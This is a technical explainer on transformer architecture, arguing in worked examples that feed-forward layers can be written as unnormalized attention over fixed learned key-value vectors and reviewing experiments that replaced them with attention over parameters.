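# Transformer feed-forward layers read as attention over fixed learned vectors

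## What do the feed-forward and attention layers of a transformer do?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly updating a list of numbers for each item. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. The network is a stack of similar blocks (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each with two main parts. A self-attention layer brings information from other positions in the text to the current one. A feed-forward layer, often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron, then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

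Attention can be described as a kind of memory. The layer compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a mixture of the values that belong to the best-matching keys. The feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. Its formula is close enough to the attention formula that many researchers also read it as a lookup, in a memory whose contents are learned in training and stay the same for every text. How well this reading explains where language models store facts depends on the details of both layers.

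### The residual stream

Given the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the sentence has five positions. The model looks up a trained vector, called the embedding, for each token, and the original design adds a second vector that marks the position. Each position then has a vector x of d numbers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, d was 512, and it can reach the tens of thousands in large models.

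Each layer computes an output of the same size d and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers the residual stream. The stream itself does no computing. Layers affect one another by reading from it and adding to it, and a layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

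After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It uses only the vector at the last position for this prediction. In the example, that position holds "of", which by itself gives almost no information about the next word. For the model to give "France" a high probability, the blocks must add information about Paris to the vector at that position.

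### Self-attention

The basic operation in both layers is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions, so it serves as a score for how well two vectors match.

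An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. One head has three trained matrices, and it uses them to make three new vectors from the vector xⱼ at each position j:

query qⱼ = W_Q xⱼ, key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

For example, suppose x = (1, 2). If W_Q swaps the two entries, the query is (2, 1). If W_K doubles them, the key is (2, 4). If W_V keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, the value is (1, 0). The query belongs to the position that receives information. Another position's key determines how strongly that position matches the query, and its value is the information it passes on.

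To compute the output at position i, the head first scores every position j by sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k, where d_k is the length of the queries and keys. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with d_k. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With d_k = 64, undivided scores would typically be around 8 in size, and the next step would put nearly all the weight on one key and leave almost no gradient to learn from. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the scores to around 1.

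The next step is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 become exactly the same three numbers, because only the differences between scores matter. The results are the coefficients aᵢⱼ (most papers call them attention weights), and the head multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up:

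oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

A language model that generates text also needs a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so no position can draw on tokens that come after it.

Suppose that, for the vector at "of", one head computes a score of 2 with "Paris", 1 with "capital" and 0 with "of" itself, and that the scores with "is" and "the" are low enough to ignore. The head's output is then 0.67 v_Paris + 0.24 v_capital + 0.09 v_of. A final matrix W_O maps this output back to d numbers, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The vector at "of" now contains some information about Paris. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the basic function of attention heads, which move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another.

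The softmax coefficients share a denominator that grows with every new score, so adding a score lowers the existing coefficients. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrate this with invented scores for a text about the discovery of DNA's structure. When the text names Crick, Watson and Wilkins, the position of "Crick" gives its own value a coefficient of 0.34. Adding Franklin's name lowers that coefficient to 0.28, although Crick's query and key have not changed.

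The base model of 2017 had eight heads with d_k = 64, for a total of 512 dimensions, the same as the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as concatenating the eight outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own matrix W_O and adding each result to the stream independently.

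### The feed-forward layer

After attention, the vector at "of" goes through the feed-forward layer alone. The layer applies the same weights at all five positions, but it never combines two of them. In the column-vector form that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, use, its formula is

FF(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ has m rows and d columns, so it turns the d numbers of x into m numbers, one for each hidden unit. The function f then acts on each of the m numbers separately, and W₂, with d rows and m columns, turns the results back into d numbers. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are trained offsets, called biases. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out, as do the Llama, PaLM and OLMo models.

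The original transformer used the rectified linear unit for f, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Models such as BERT and GPT use the Gaussian error linear unit. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z.

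| z | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU(z) | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |

ReLU and GELU give nearly the same output for large inputs of either sign. They differ near zero, where ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs while GELU outputs small negative numbers. The clearest difference from softmax is that both functions compute each output from its own input alone, so one hidden unit's activation can rise without lowering another's.

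Without f the layer would be pointless as a separate two-step device, because W₂W₁ is itself just one matrix. With f, a few hidden units can already compute things that no matrix can. Yang and colleagues give a recipe for the larger of two numbers, which needs three hidden units:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y − x)

For x = 3 and y = 5, the three terms are 3, 0 and 2, which sum to 5. For x = 3 and y = 1, they are 3, 0 and 0, which sum to 3.

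Trained layers are far wider. In the classic design m is four times d, so the 2017 base model, with a stream of 512 dimensions, had m = 2,048 hidden units per layer. The two feed-forward matrices then have 2 × 4d² = 8d² parameters, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also gives as typical. The attention layer has 4d², from one d-by-d matrix each for queries, keys, values and output, with all heads combined. For d = 512, that is about 2.1 million parameters in the feed-forward layer and 1.05 million in the attention layer. Ignoring biases and other small items, the feed-forward layer has two thirds of the block's parameters. The proportions are different in designs that add a third, gating matrix, or that choose among several feed-forward layers for each token.

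Elhage and colleagues point out that feed-forward layers are so wide that their hidden units cannot each write to a separate dimension of the residual stream, so their contributions have to overlap. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier feed-forward layers have 100 hidden units for every dimension of the stream.

### Layer normalization

One more operation sits between these layers. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed to stabilize training by computing a mean and a standard deviation over all the units of one layer, separately for each example. In a transformer the units are the d entries of the vector at one position:

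LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, g and b are a trained gain and bias, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, x = (1, 1, 5, 5) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so with a gain of one and no bias, the result is (−1, −1, 1, 1). The vector (10, 10, 50, 50) gives the same result, because the operation discards the overall size of the vector and keeps its pattern. Some later models, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector, without subtracting the mean.

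Layer normalization, which rescales a vector before or after a layer uses it, is separate from the normalization in softmax, which makes the coefficients inside the attention layer sum to one. A feed-forward layer normally receives a layer-normalized input, but the sum of its hidden units is still unconstrained.

The placement of layer normalization has changed. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after each addition, as LN(x + Layer(x)), which rescales the residual stream at every step. Pre-norm instead applies it only to the copy of the vector that enters a layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) compared the two and found that with pre-norm the gradients neither explode nor vanish at the start of training. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) described pre-norm as prevalent and the original placement as replaced, but noted that the vectors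 in a pre-norm stream can grow exponentially from layer to layer. A newer variant, Peri-LN, normalizes both the input and the output of each layer.

With pre-norm, the whole path of a vector through one block takes two lines:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + FF(LN(x′))

The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, while the feed-forward term depends only on x′. Most work on the inner workings of language models assumes this arrangement because it makes the residual stream a plain sum.

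### What counts as a stored fact

Here, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model stores the fact if it gives the object a high probability when a prompt contains the subject and relation but nothing that supplies the object. The last condition excludes answers copied from the prompt. If the prompt includes "In this novel Paris is the capital of Burgundy", the model can later complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Burgundy" by using attention to copy the word, without any stored knowledge of Burgundy. Completing "The capital of France is" would be a separate test because it reverses the subject and object. The definition covers only the model's behavior, so a fact might be stored in a handful of weights or spread over millions.

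If a model recalls a fact that the prompt does not contain, the fact must be stored somewhere in the weights. Researchers want to know where, both for scientific reasons and because finding the weights behind an outdated fact might let them correct it without retraining the model. The feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look because they have most of each block's parameters. Yet Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) observed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that most analysis had focused on attention. A year later, Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding feed-forward layers than attention, and left them out of most of their study.

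The feed-forward layers' large share of the parameters is weak evidence by itself that they store a transformer's associations, because other parts of the network can store them too. Elhage and colleagues noted that a model with only an embedding and an unembedding matrix can already represent the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They also showed that a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer learns patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. An earlier "Paris" and a current "of" raising the probability of "France" would be one such pattern.

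The formula for a feed-forward layer doesn't determine whether the layer works as a lookup table. Yang and colleagues show how to build one that does. For example, it can compute the exclusive or of two bits with four hidden units, one for each possible input. The incoming weights make exactly one unit active for each input, and that unit's outgoing weight is the answer, 0 or 1. The layer that finds the larger of two numbers has the same formula, but none of its units stores an answer, and it gets the result only by adding the units' contributions.

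Vaswani and colleagues remarked in an appendix that a feed-forward layer can be seen as attention over trained parameters, and Geva and colleagues went further and called these layers memories. Both descriptions start from a formula that applies equally well to a layer that implements a lookup table and one that computes a maximum. The formula therefore can't settle whether a trained feed-forward layer that helps turn "Paris is the capital of" into "France" looks up the answer or only has the form of a layer that could.

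## In what sense is a feed-forward layer attention over fixed vectors?

Saying that a feed-forward layer is attention over fixed vectors can mean three things. The weakest is that the layer's output is a sum of learned vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how well the input matches a second learned vector. Simple algebra shows that this holds for every layer of the form W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. A stronger meaning is that the layer gives the same output as softmax attention over the same vectors, which is false in general. The third is that ordinary softmax heads could reproduce the layer's output if they had suitable weights and one extra token. They can do this exactly for some choices of f and approximately for others, but it takes one head for every hidden unit.

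### From two matrices to a sum over slots

Without biases, the layer is FF(x) = W₂ f(W₁x). We write kᵢ for row i of W₁ and vᵢ for column i of W₂. Both have d entries, like x.

Multiplying W₁ by x produces one dot product per row, so hidden unit i gets the score x · kᵢ. The function f turns this score into a coefficient, aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ), without using any other score. Multiplying W₂ by the list of coefficients then adds up the columns of W₂, each scaled by its own coefficient. Therefore

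FF(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · k_m)v_m = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ)vᵢ

Only the notation is new. The two sides are equal for every x, and for every f that acts on each number separately.

In attention terms, x is the query, kᵢ is a key and vᵢ is a value. The key is made up of one hidden unit's incoming weights, and the value of its outgoing weights. Each key-value pair is a slot, so a layer with m hidden units has m slots. Unlike the keys and values of an attention head, these are trained parameters and stay the same for every text.

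A small layer with d = 2 and m = 3 shows the arithmetic. Let its keys be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and its values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For the input x = (2, 1), the three scores are 2, 1 and −2 + 1 = −1. ReLU turns them into the coefficients 2, 1 and 0, so the output is

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (1, 1) = (2, 1)

The third slot contributes nothing, because the input points away from its key. With GELU, its coefficient would be −0.16, so the layer would subtract 0.16 times the value (1, 1). Geva and colleagues describe the coefficients as non-negative, which is true for ReLU but not GELU.

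### The two biases

With both biases, the sum becomes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ + βᵢ)vᵢ + b₂

where βᵢ is entry i of the first bias, b₁. This number moves the threshold at which a slot becomes active. In the example, β₁ = −1.5 would lower the first coefficient from 2 to 0.5. Setting β₃ = 2 would raise the third from 0 to 1, so a large enough bias can switch on a slot whose key points away from the input.

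We can turn the formula back into a plain sum over slots by absorbing both biases. For the first, we append 1 to every input and βᵢ to every key, so the score becomes (x, 1) · (kᵢ, βᵢ) = x · kᵢ + βᵢ. The second bias needs one more slot, with the key (0, …, 0, 1) and the value b₂. Its score is 1 for every input, and ReLU(1) = 1, so it always adds exactly b₂. With GELU, the coefficient would be about 0.84, so the value would have to be b₂/GELU(1). The same method works for any f that is nonzero for at least one input.

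Suppose the small layer has β₁ = −1.5, zeros elsewhere in b₁, and b₂ = (0, 3). The input becomes (2, 1, 1). The keys become (1, 0, −1.5), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the fourth value is (0, 3). The scores are 0.5, 1, −1 and 1, and the output is (0.5, 4), which matches the original formula.

Papers treat the biases differently, which can make their formulas look less alike than they are. Geva and colleagues omit both biases when they compare the layer with a memory, and later restore the output bias. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from a formula with both. The choice makes no difference to the algebra, but the always-on slot is an odd memory because it returns the same vector for every query.

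### What "unnormalized attention" means

Unlike softmax weights, the coefficients of a feed-forward layer need not sum to one. The layer is therefore exactly unnormalized attention over its parameters, if attention is defined broadly enough.

Not every definition of unnormalized attention covers a feed-forward layer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) defines unnormalized dot attention as the sum Σᵢ (kᵢ · q)vᵢ, where q is the query. The coefficient is the bare score, with no function f applied to it. Under this definition, a feed-forward layer is attention only if one removes the ReLU, which reduces the layer to the single matrix W₂W₁. Calling the whole layer unnormalized attention requires allowing any pointwise f between the score and the coefficient. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the layer's nonlinearity part of the definition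 of attention.

A second apparent difference is that an attention head multiplies x by a query matrix W_Q before comparing it with the keys, while a feed-forward layer compares x directly. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, points out that adding a query matrix to a feed-forward layer would gain nothing. When the keys are fixed, one can absorb the matrix into them:

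(W_Q x) · k = x · (W_Qᵀ k)

where W_Qᵀ is W_Q with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, if W_Q swaps the two entries of x, then comparing the swapped vector with the key (1, 0) is the same as comparing x itself with (0, 1). Even a separate query matrix for each slot would add nothing, for the same reason. The division by √d_k disappears in the same way, by shortening the keys. The conversion does not always work in reverse, however. In the base model of 2017, a head's queries have 64 dimensions, so all the absorbed keys of one head would lie in a 64-dimensional part of the 512-dimensional stream. The keys of a feed-forward layer can point in any direction.

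Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, write the feed-forward and attention layers as one formula, Σᵢ κ(kᵢ, q)vᵢ, where κ measures how well a key matches the query. For the feed-forward layer κ is ReLU(kᵢ · q), and for attention it is exp(kᵢ · q/√d_k). Both layers fit this formula only because it leaves out attention's softmax denominator.

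In the small example, a feed-forward layer with f = exp has coefficients 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, and its output is (7.757, 3.086). The softmax denominator is the sum of these coefficients, 10.475. Dividing the output by it gives (0.74, 0.29), which is the output of softmax attention over the same keys and values. Softmax attention over fixed vectors is therefore a feed-forward layer with an exponential activation, whose output is divided by the sum of all the slots' coefficients.

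Most current language models use gated layers. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes one such design, SwiGLU, as standard in open models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Each slot in a gated layer has two vectors, gᵢ and kᵢ, that are multiplied with the input x, and its coefficient is the product f(x · gᵢ)(x · kᵢ). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that this coefficient can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

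### Why softmax over the same vectors gives a different output

The table applies four functions to the same scores, with the same values.

| Function | Slot 1 (score 2) | Slot 2 (score 1) | Slot 3 (score −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| GELU | 1.954 | 0.841 | −0.159 | (1.80, 0.68) |
| exp | 7.389 | 2.718 | 0.368 | (7.76, 3.09) |
| softmax | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | (0.74, 0.29) |

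Softmax cannot produce the ReLU output of (2, 1) with any choice of keys. Its coefficients are positive and sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of the values. That average lies inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where no coordinate exceeds 1.

Larger values would solve the problem for this input but not for all inputs. Without biases, doubling x doubles the output of a ReLU layer, so the output can grow without limit. A weighted average of fixed values, however, can never be longer than the longest of them. Hence no finite set of fixed keys and values under a single softmax can match this ReLU layer everywhere, although one might come close for inputs of limited size.

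The two layers can agree by coincidence. With one slot and a score of 1, for instance, both ReLU and softmax give a coefficient of 1. But the layers are equivalent only if they agree on every input, and they differ on the first input in the example. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) turns a feed-forward layer into an attention layer by replacing ReLU with softmax and deleting the biases. The resulting layer is not equivalent to the original and has to be trained.

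### Simulating the layer with one head per hidden unit

Softmax attention can still reproduce a feed-forward layer if it isn't limited to a single softmax over the m slots. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves this for layers that use the sigmoid linear unit, SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. SiLU has nearly the same shape as GELU, which uses the normal probability Φ in place of σ.

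The proof depends on what softmax does with only two scores, s and t. The coefficient of the first is

exp(s)/(exp(s) + exp(t)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − t))) = σ(s − t)

When a head divides its attention between two positions with scores s and t, the softmax gives the first position a weight of σ(s − t), where σ is the sigmoid. If the value at the first position is s − t and the value at the second is zero, the head outputs (s − t)σ(s − t), which is SiLU applied to s − t.

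To arrange this, the construction adds one coordinate to every vector and one constant token to the sequence. Ordinary tokens have a 0 in the new coordinate, and the constant token is (0, …, 0, 1). A mask restricts each ordinary token to itself and the constant token. Each hidden unit gets its own head, in which the query, key and value are single numbers:

| Position | Query from the current token | Key | Score | Value |
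|---|---|---|---|---|
| current token | x · kᵢ | 0 | 0 | x · kᵢ |
| constant token | x · kᵢ | −1 | −x · kᵢ | 0 |

The two scores differ by x · kᵢ, so the current token gets the coefficient σ(x · kᵢ). Multiplying this by the token's value, x · kᵢ, gives SiLU(x · kᵢ), which the head's output matrix turns into SiLU(x · kᵢ)vᵢ. The layer adds up its heads, so m such heads produce exactly the slot sum with f = SiLU. At the constant token, the mask allows attention only to that token, whose value is zero, so the heads add nothing and the token remains available to the next layer.

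For the first slot of the small example, the query is 2 and the two scores are 0 and −2. Softmax gives the current token a coefficient of 0.881, and multiplying by the value 2 gives 1.762. The other two heads give 0.731 and −0.269. Summing the three value vectors, weighted by these results, gives (1.49, 0.46), which is the output of the small layer when f is SiLU.

The theorem also covers stretched versions of SiLU, of the form a₁SiLU(a₂z), which Huben and Morris use to approximate more common activation functions. As c grows, SiLU(cz)/c approaches ReLU(z), and the gap is never more than 0.28/c. With c = 10, the three heads in the example output (1.99995, 0.99991), close to the ReLU layer's (2, 1). The error in one coefficient is then at most about 0.028, reached for scores near 0.13 or −0.13. No such limit gives GELU, but SiLU(1.702z)/1.702, an approximation Hendrycks and Gimpel gave when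 they introduced GELU, stays within about 0.02 of it for every z.

The theorem assumes a layer without biases, but it also applies to a layer with biases if one first moves them into the keys and an extra slot, as above. This requires a coordinate that equals 1 at every ordinary token, separate from the one that marks the constant token.

#### What the heads attend to

The simulation gives only limited support for reading the layer as a memory, because each head divides its attention between the current token and the constant token instead of looking something up among the m slots. The key kᵢ becomes part of the head's query and value matrices, and vᵢ becomes its output matrix. The only fixed vector the heads attend to is the constant token, which is the same for all of them and has a value of zero.

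This is also how softmax heads can match a layer that a softmax over fixed values can't. The value at the current token is x · kᵢ, which grows with x, so the output has no upper limit. Each slot has its own softmax over two scores, so one slot's coefficient can rise without lowering another's, as in a feed-forward layer. Huben and Morris describe a hidden unit as an attention head with an internal dimension of 1 and a very restrictive mask. They add that the architecture of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, in which heads attend to trained vectors as well as tokens, could implement the construction with a single trained vector shared by all heads.

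#### The cost in heads

Each feed-forward layer in GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden units, so the simulation would add 49,152 heads to each block, 512 times the 96 heads already in its attention layer. Across all 96 blocks, it would add about 4.7 million heads.

The number of parameters need not grow much. All the new heads in a layer can share one key matrix, and each head's query and value matrices are the same, so a head has to store only kᵢ and vᵢ, as the hidden unit did. But the new heads require more computation, because each one performs an attention operation to produce a single number per token. The construction is useful as a proof, and perhaps for applying tools made for attention heads to hidden units, but it would be a wasteful way to run a model.

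The construction also needs the special mask, because a language model's usual mask lets a token attend to all earlier tokens, which would put many more scores into each softmax. A related construction avoids the special mask by writing each token's position into the residual stream, with one coordinate per position. The weights use these coordinates to give every unwanted position a score far below the two that matter. For a context of N tokens, this adds N + 1 coordinates, one for each token and one for the constant token. In GPT-3, with N = 2,048, the stream would grow 17%, from 12,288 to 14,337 dimensions. On random matrices with 20 tokens and 30 dimensions, the output differed from that of the ordinary feed-forward layer by at most about 10⁻¹³.

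The first version of this construction needed three attention layers. One applied W₁, the next applied SiLU to each hidden number, and the last applied W₂. The residual stream had to hold all the hidden numbers between these steps, which would have widened GPT-3's to 63,489 dimensions. A single layer is enough because a head's matrices can do the multiplications before and after the softmax.

Both versions ignore layer normalization, which would rescale the added coordinates. They also have to prevent the original attention heads from attending to the constant token, because its score would otherwise add a term to every softmax denominator and change what those heads compute.

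#### A lookup table for the activation function

Softmax attention can also imitate ReLU in a way that is closer to a lookup. In *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a function that clips its input to the range from a to b. With a = 0 and a large b, this is ReLU capped at b. They place p evenly spaced numbers between the limits and choose the weights so that the number nearest to the input gets by far the highest score. The value attached to each number is the number itself, so the head returns a rounded version of the right answer.

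The error is at most (b − a)/p, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the softmax becomes sharper. With a = 0, b = 4 and p = 400, the rounding error is at most 0.01. Hu and colleagues also prove that two attention layers, with no feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. The head here does retrieve a stored value, but that value comes from a table of the activation function and has nothing to do with Paris or France. These results show that attention could replace a feed-forward layer in principle, but they are not evidence about what a trained feed-forward layer has stored.

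### How much the exact identity establishes

The slot sum is exact, but it isn't specific to transformers. Any network with two matrices and a pointwise function between them can be written the same way, whether it classifies images or predicts house prices. The derivation uses nothing about language, training or the layer's place in a larger model.

A single matrix is enough for a similar rewriting. Irie and colleagues start from the fact that gradient descent builds a weight matrix by adding up small changes. Each change is the product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received at that moment in training. If W₀ is the initial matrix, the trained layer computes

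Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x)eₜ

This is unnormalized attention in their sense, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. They recorded these pairs for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 3,000 training steps of 128 images each, every linear layer had 384,000 pairs, though each hidden layer had only 800 units. So the weights of a hidden layer can be read as 800 keys or as a memory of 384,000 training inputs, and both descriptions give the correct output.

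The results underlying this form date from the 1960s, and Irie and colleagues remark that there is "no technical gain" in describing them in terms of keys and attention. They chose those terms because readers now know them. They also note that a linear layer can be written in this form in more than one way. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix can be written with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the same two vectors as values, or with the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the values (½, ½) and (½, −½).

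A feed-forward layer is less arbitrary in this respect because of f. One can't rotate the keys of a ReLU layer and undo the rotation in the values, since ReLU acts on each score in between. This is a good reason to study individual hidden units rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, though it doesn't guarantee that a unit means anything. One can still multiply a key by 10 and divide its value by 10, which leaves the output of a ReLU layer unchanged but makes the coefficient ten times as large. To compare how much two slots contribute, one must therefore consider the lengths of their values as well as their coefficients.

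The analogy also works in reverse. Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, treat an attention head as a two-layer network whose weights come from the context. The head's scores are the inputs to the hidden units, and each token adds one hidden unit. They used this view to design attention layers with ReLU instead of softmax, which outperformed softmax attention with the same number of parameters. If each kind of layer can be described as a version of the other, the shared formula gives no reason to regard memory as more basic than computation.

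The small layer from the beginning of this section fits both descriptions. One can say that x = (2, 1) matches the first two keys and retrieves their values, but not the third value, (1, 1). But the first coordinate of the output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂ whenever x₁ is not negative. For (1, 3), the coefficients are 1, 3 and 2, and the output is (3, 5). The third slot contributes 2 of the 3 in the first coordinate, which is the amount by which x₂ exceeds x₁. Describing (1, 1) as a stored item is consistent with the algebra but leaves out the slot's role in computing the maximum.

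## Can attention over learned vectors replace the feed-forward layer?

Softmax attention over fixed vectors can't in general reproduce the output of a ReLU layer, but a model may not need it to. If attention over learned vectors replaces the feed-forward layer before training starts, all the other weights can adapt to the change. Researchers have tried this several times since 2017. The early replacements performed about as well as the ReLU layers of the time. A larger model from 2024 also performed well, but it replaced softmax with a function much closer to an ordinary activation. In a 2025 test, attention over learned vectors performed clearly worse than a modern gated layer.

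### The appendix of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues made the first attempt. The June 2017 version of their paper has an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", where the two layers are the matrices W₁ and W₂. They kept self-attention unchanged and replaced each feed-forward layer with a second attention layer, whose keys and values were trained parameters. Each head made a 64-dimensional query from the vector at the current position, compared it with the head's own learned keys, and averaged the learned values using softmax weights. They multiplied the learned vectors by √512, about 22.6, to bring them closer to the size of ordinary activations.

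They trained two versions on English-to-German translation, each with as many parameters as the base model:

| Model | Heads | Slots per head | Perplexity | BLEU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base, with feed-forward layers | – | – | 4.92 | 25.8 | 12 hours |
| attention over parameters | 8 | 1,536 | 4.92 | 25.5 | 16 hours |
| attention over parameters | 16 | 512 | 4.86 | 25.9 | 16 hours |

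Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4.92 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 4.92 equally likely pieces, so lower is better. BLEU measures how much a model's translations overlap with human ones, so higher is better.

For comparison, halving the base model's hidden units from 2,048 to 1,024 in the same paper raised perplexity to 5.12 and lowered BLEU to 25.4. Both replacements did at least as well as the original layer on perplexity, but the 8-head version lost 0.3 BLEU points, nearly as much as the model with half the hidden units. Because the table gives one score per design on each measure and the two measures disagree, it shows only that the replacements are about as good as the original layer.

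For the version with 512 slots, the appendix text gives 8 heads and the table gives 16, but only 16 fits the stated parameter count. Each head has 2 × 512 × 64 = 65,536 parameters in its query and output matrices and another 65,536 in its 512 slots of 64 + 64 numbers. Sixteen heads therefore have 2,097,152 parameters, the same number as the feed-forward layer's 2 × 512 × 2,048, while 8 heads would have half as many.

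In theory the replacement needed no more computation than the original, but each training step took about 30% longer. The conference version of the paper omits the appendix.

### One softmax over context and persistent vectors

Sukhbaatar and colleagues went further two years later and removed the separate layer altogether. In what they call an all-attention layer, each head has its usual context slots, with keys and values computed from the tokens, and N additional slots whose keys and values are persistent vectors. A single softmax covers both. If the context slots have scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, and the persistent slots have scores rₙ and values uₙ, the head's output is

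o = (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ + Σₙ exp(rₙ)uₙ) / (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) + Σₙ exp(rₙ))

This leaves out the terms that encode relative position, which apply only to the context slots.

In the earlier example, one head had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "Paris", "capital" and "of", and coefficients of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we add two persistent slots with scores of 3 and 0, the three context coefficients fall to 0.23, 0.08 and 0.03, and the persistent slots get 0.62 and 0.03. The proportions among the context slots stay the same, but their total falls from 1 to 0.345.

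This holds in general. If C is the average that the head would return over its context slots alone, and P the average over its persistent slots alone, then

o = λC + (1 − λ)P

where λ is the context slots' share of the denominator, 0.345 in the example. The share depends on the query and on the text, so a head can rely mainly on the context at one token and mainly on its persistent vectors at the next. An ordinary block has no such trade-off, because it adds the full outputs of both layers to the residual stream.

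The order of operations also changes. In an ordinary block, the feed-forward layer reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In an all-attention layer, each query is compared with the context and the persistent vectors at the same time, so information just gathered from the context can't affect the persistent vectors' scores until the next layer.

Replacing the feed-forward layer with persistent vectors can leave the parameter count unchanged. Each of the H heads has its own N persistent key-value pairs, and each key or value has d/H entries, so a layer has 2Nd persistent parameters. This equals the 2md parameters of a feed-forward layer when N = m. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used d = 512 and 8 heads for their character-level models, with 18 layers and N = 1,024 in the small version and 36 layers and N = 2,048 in the large one.

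#### Results on three datasets

Two of the three datasets, enwik8 and text8, are Wikipedia text, which the model predicts one character at a time. The score is in bits per character, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct character. Lower scores are better, and a probability of one half corresponds to one bit.

Comparisons with older models are hard to interpret, because the all-attention models also used adaptive span, an earlier technique in which each head learns how far back to look. In the character models it could reach back 8,192 characters. Only one set of baselines, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, combined adaptive span with ordinary feed-forward layers:

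| Test set | All-attention | Feed-forward layers, same span method |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |

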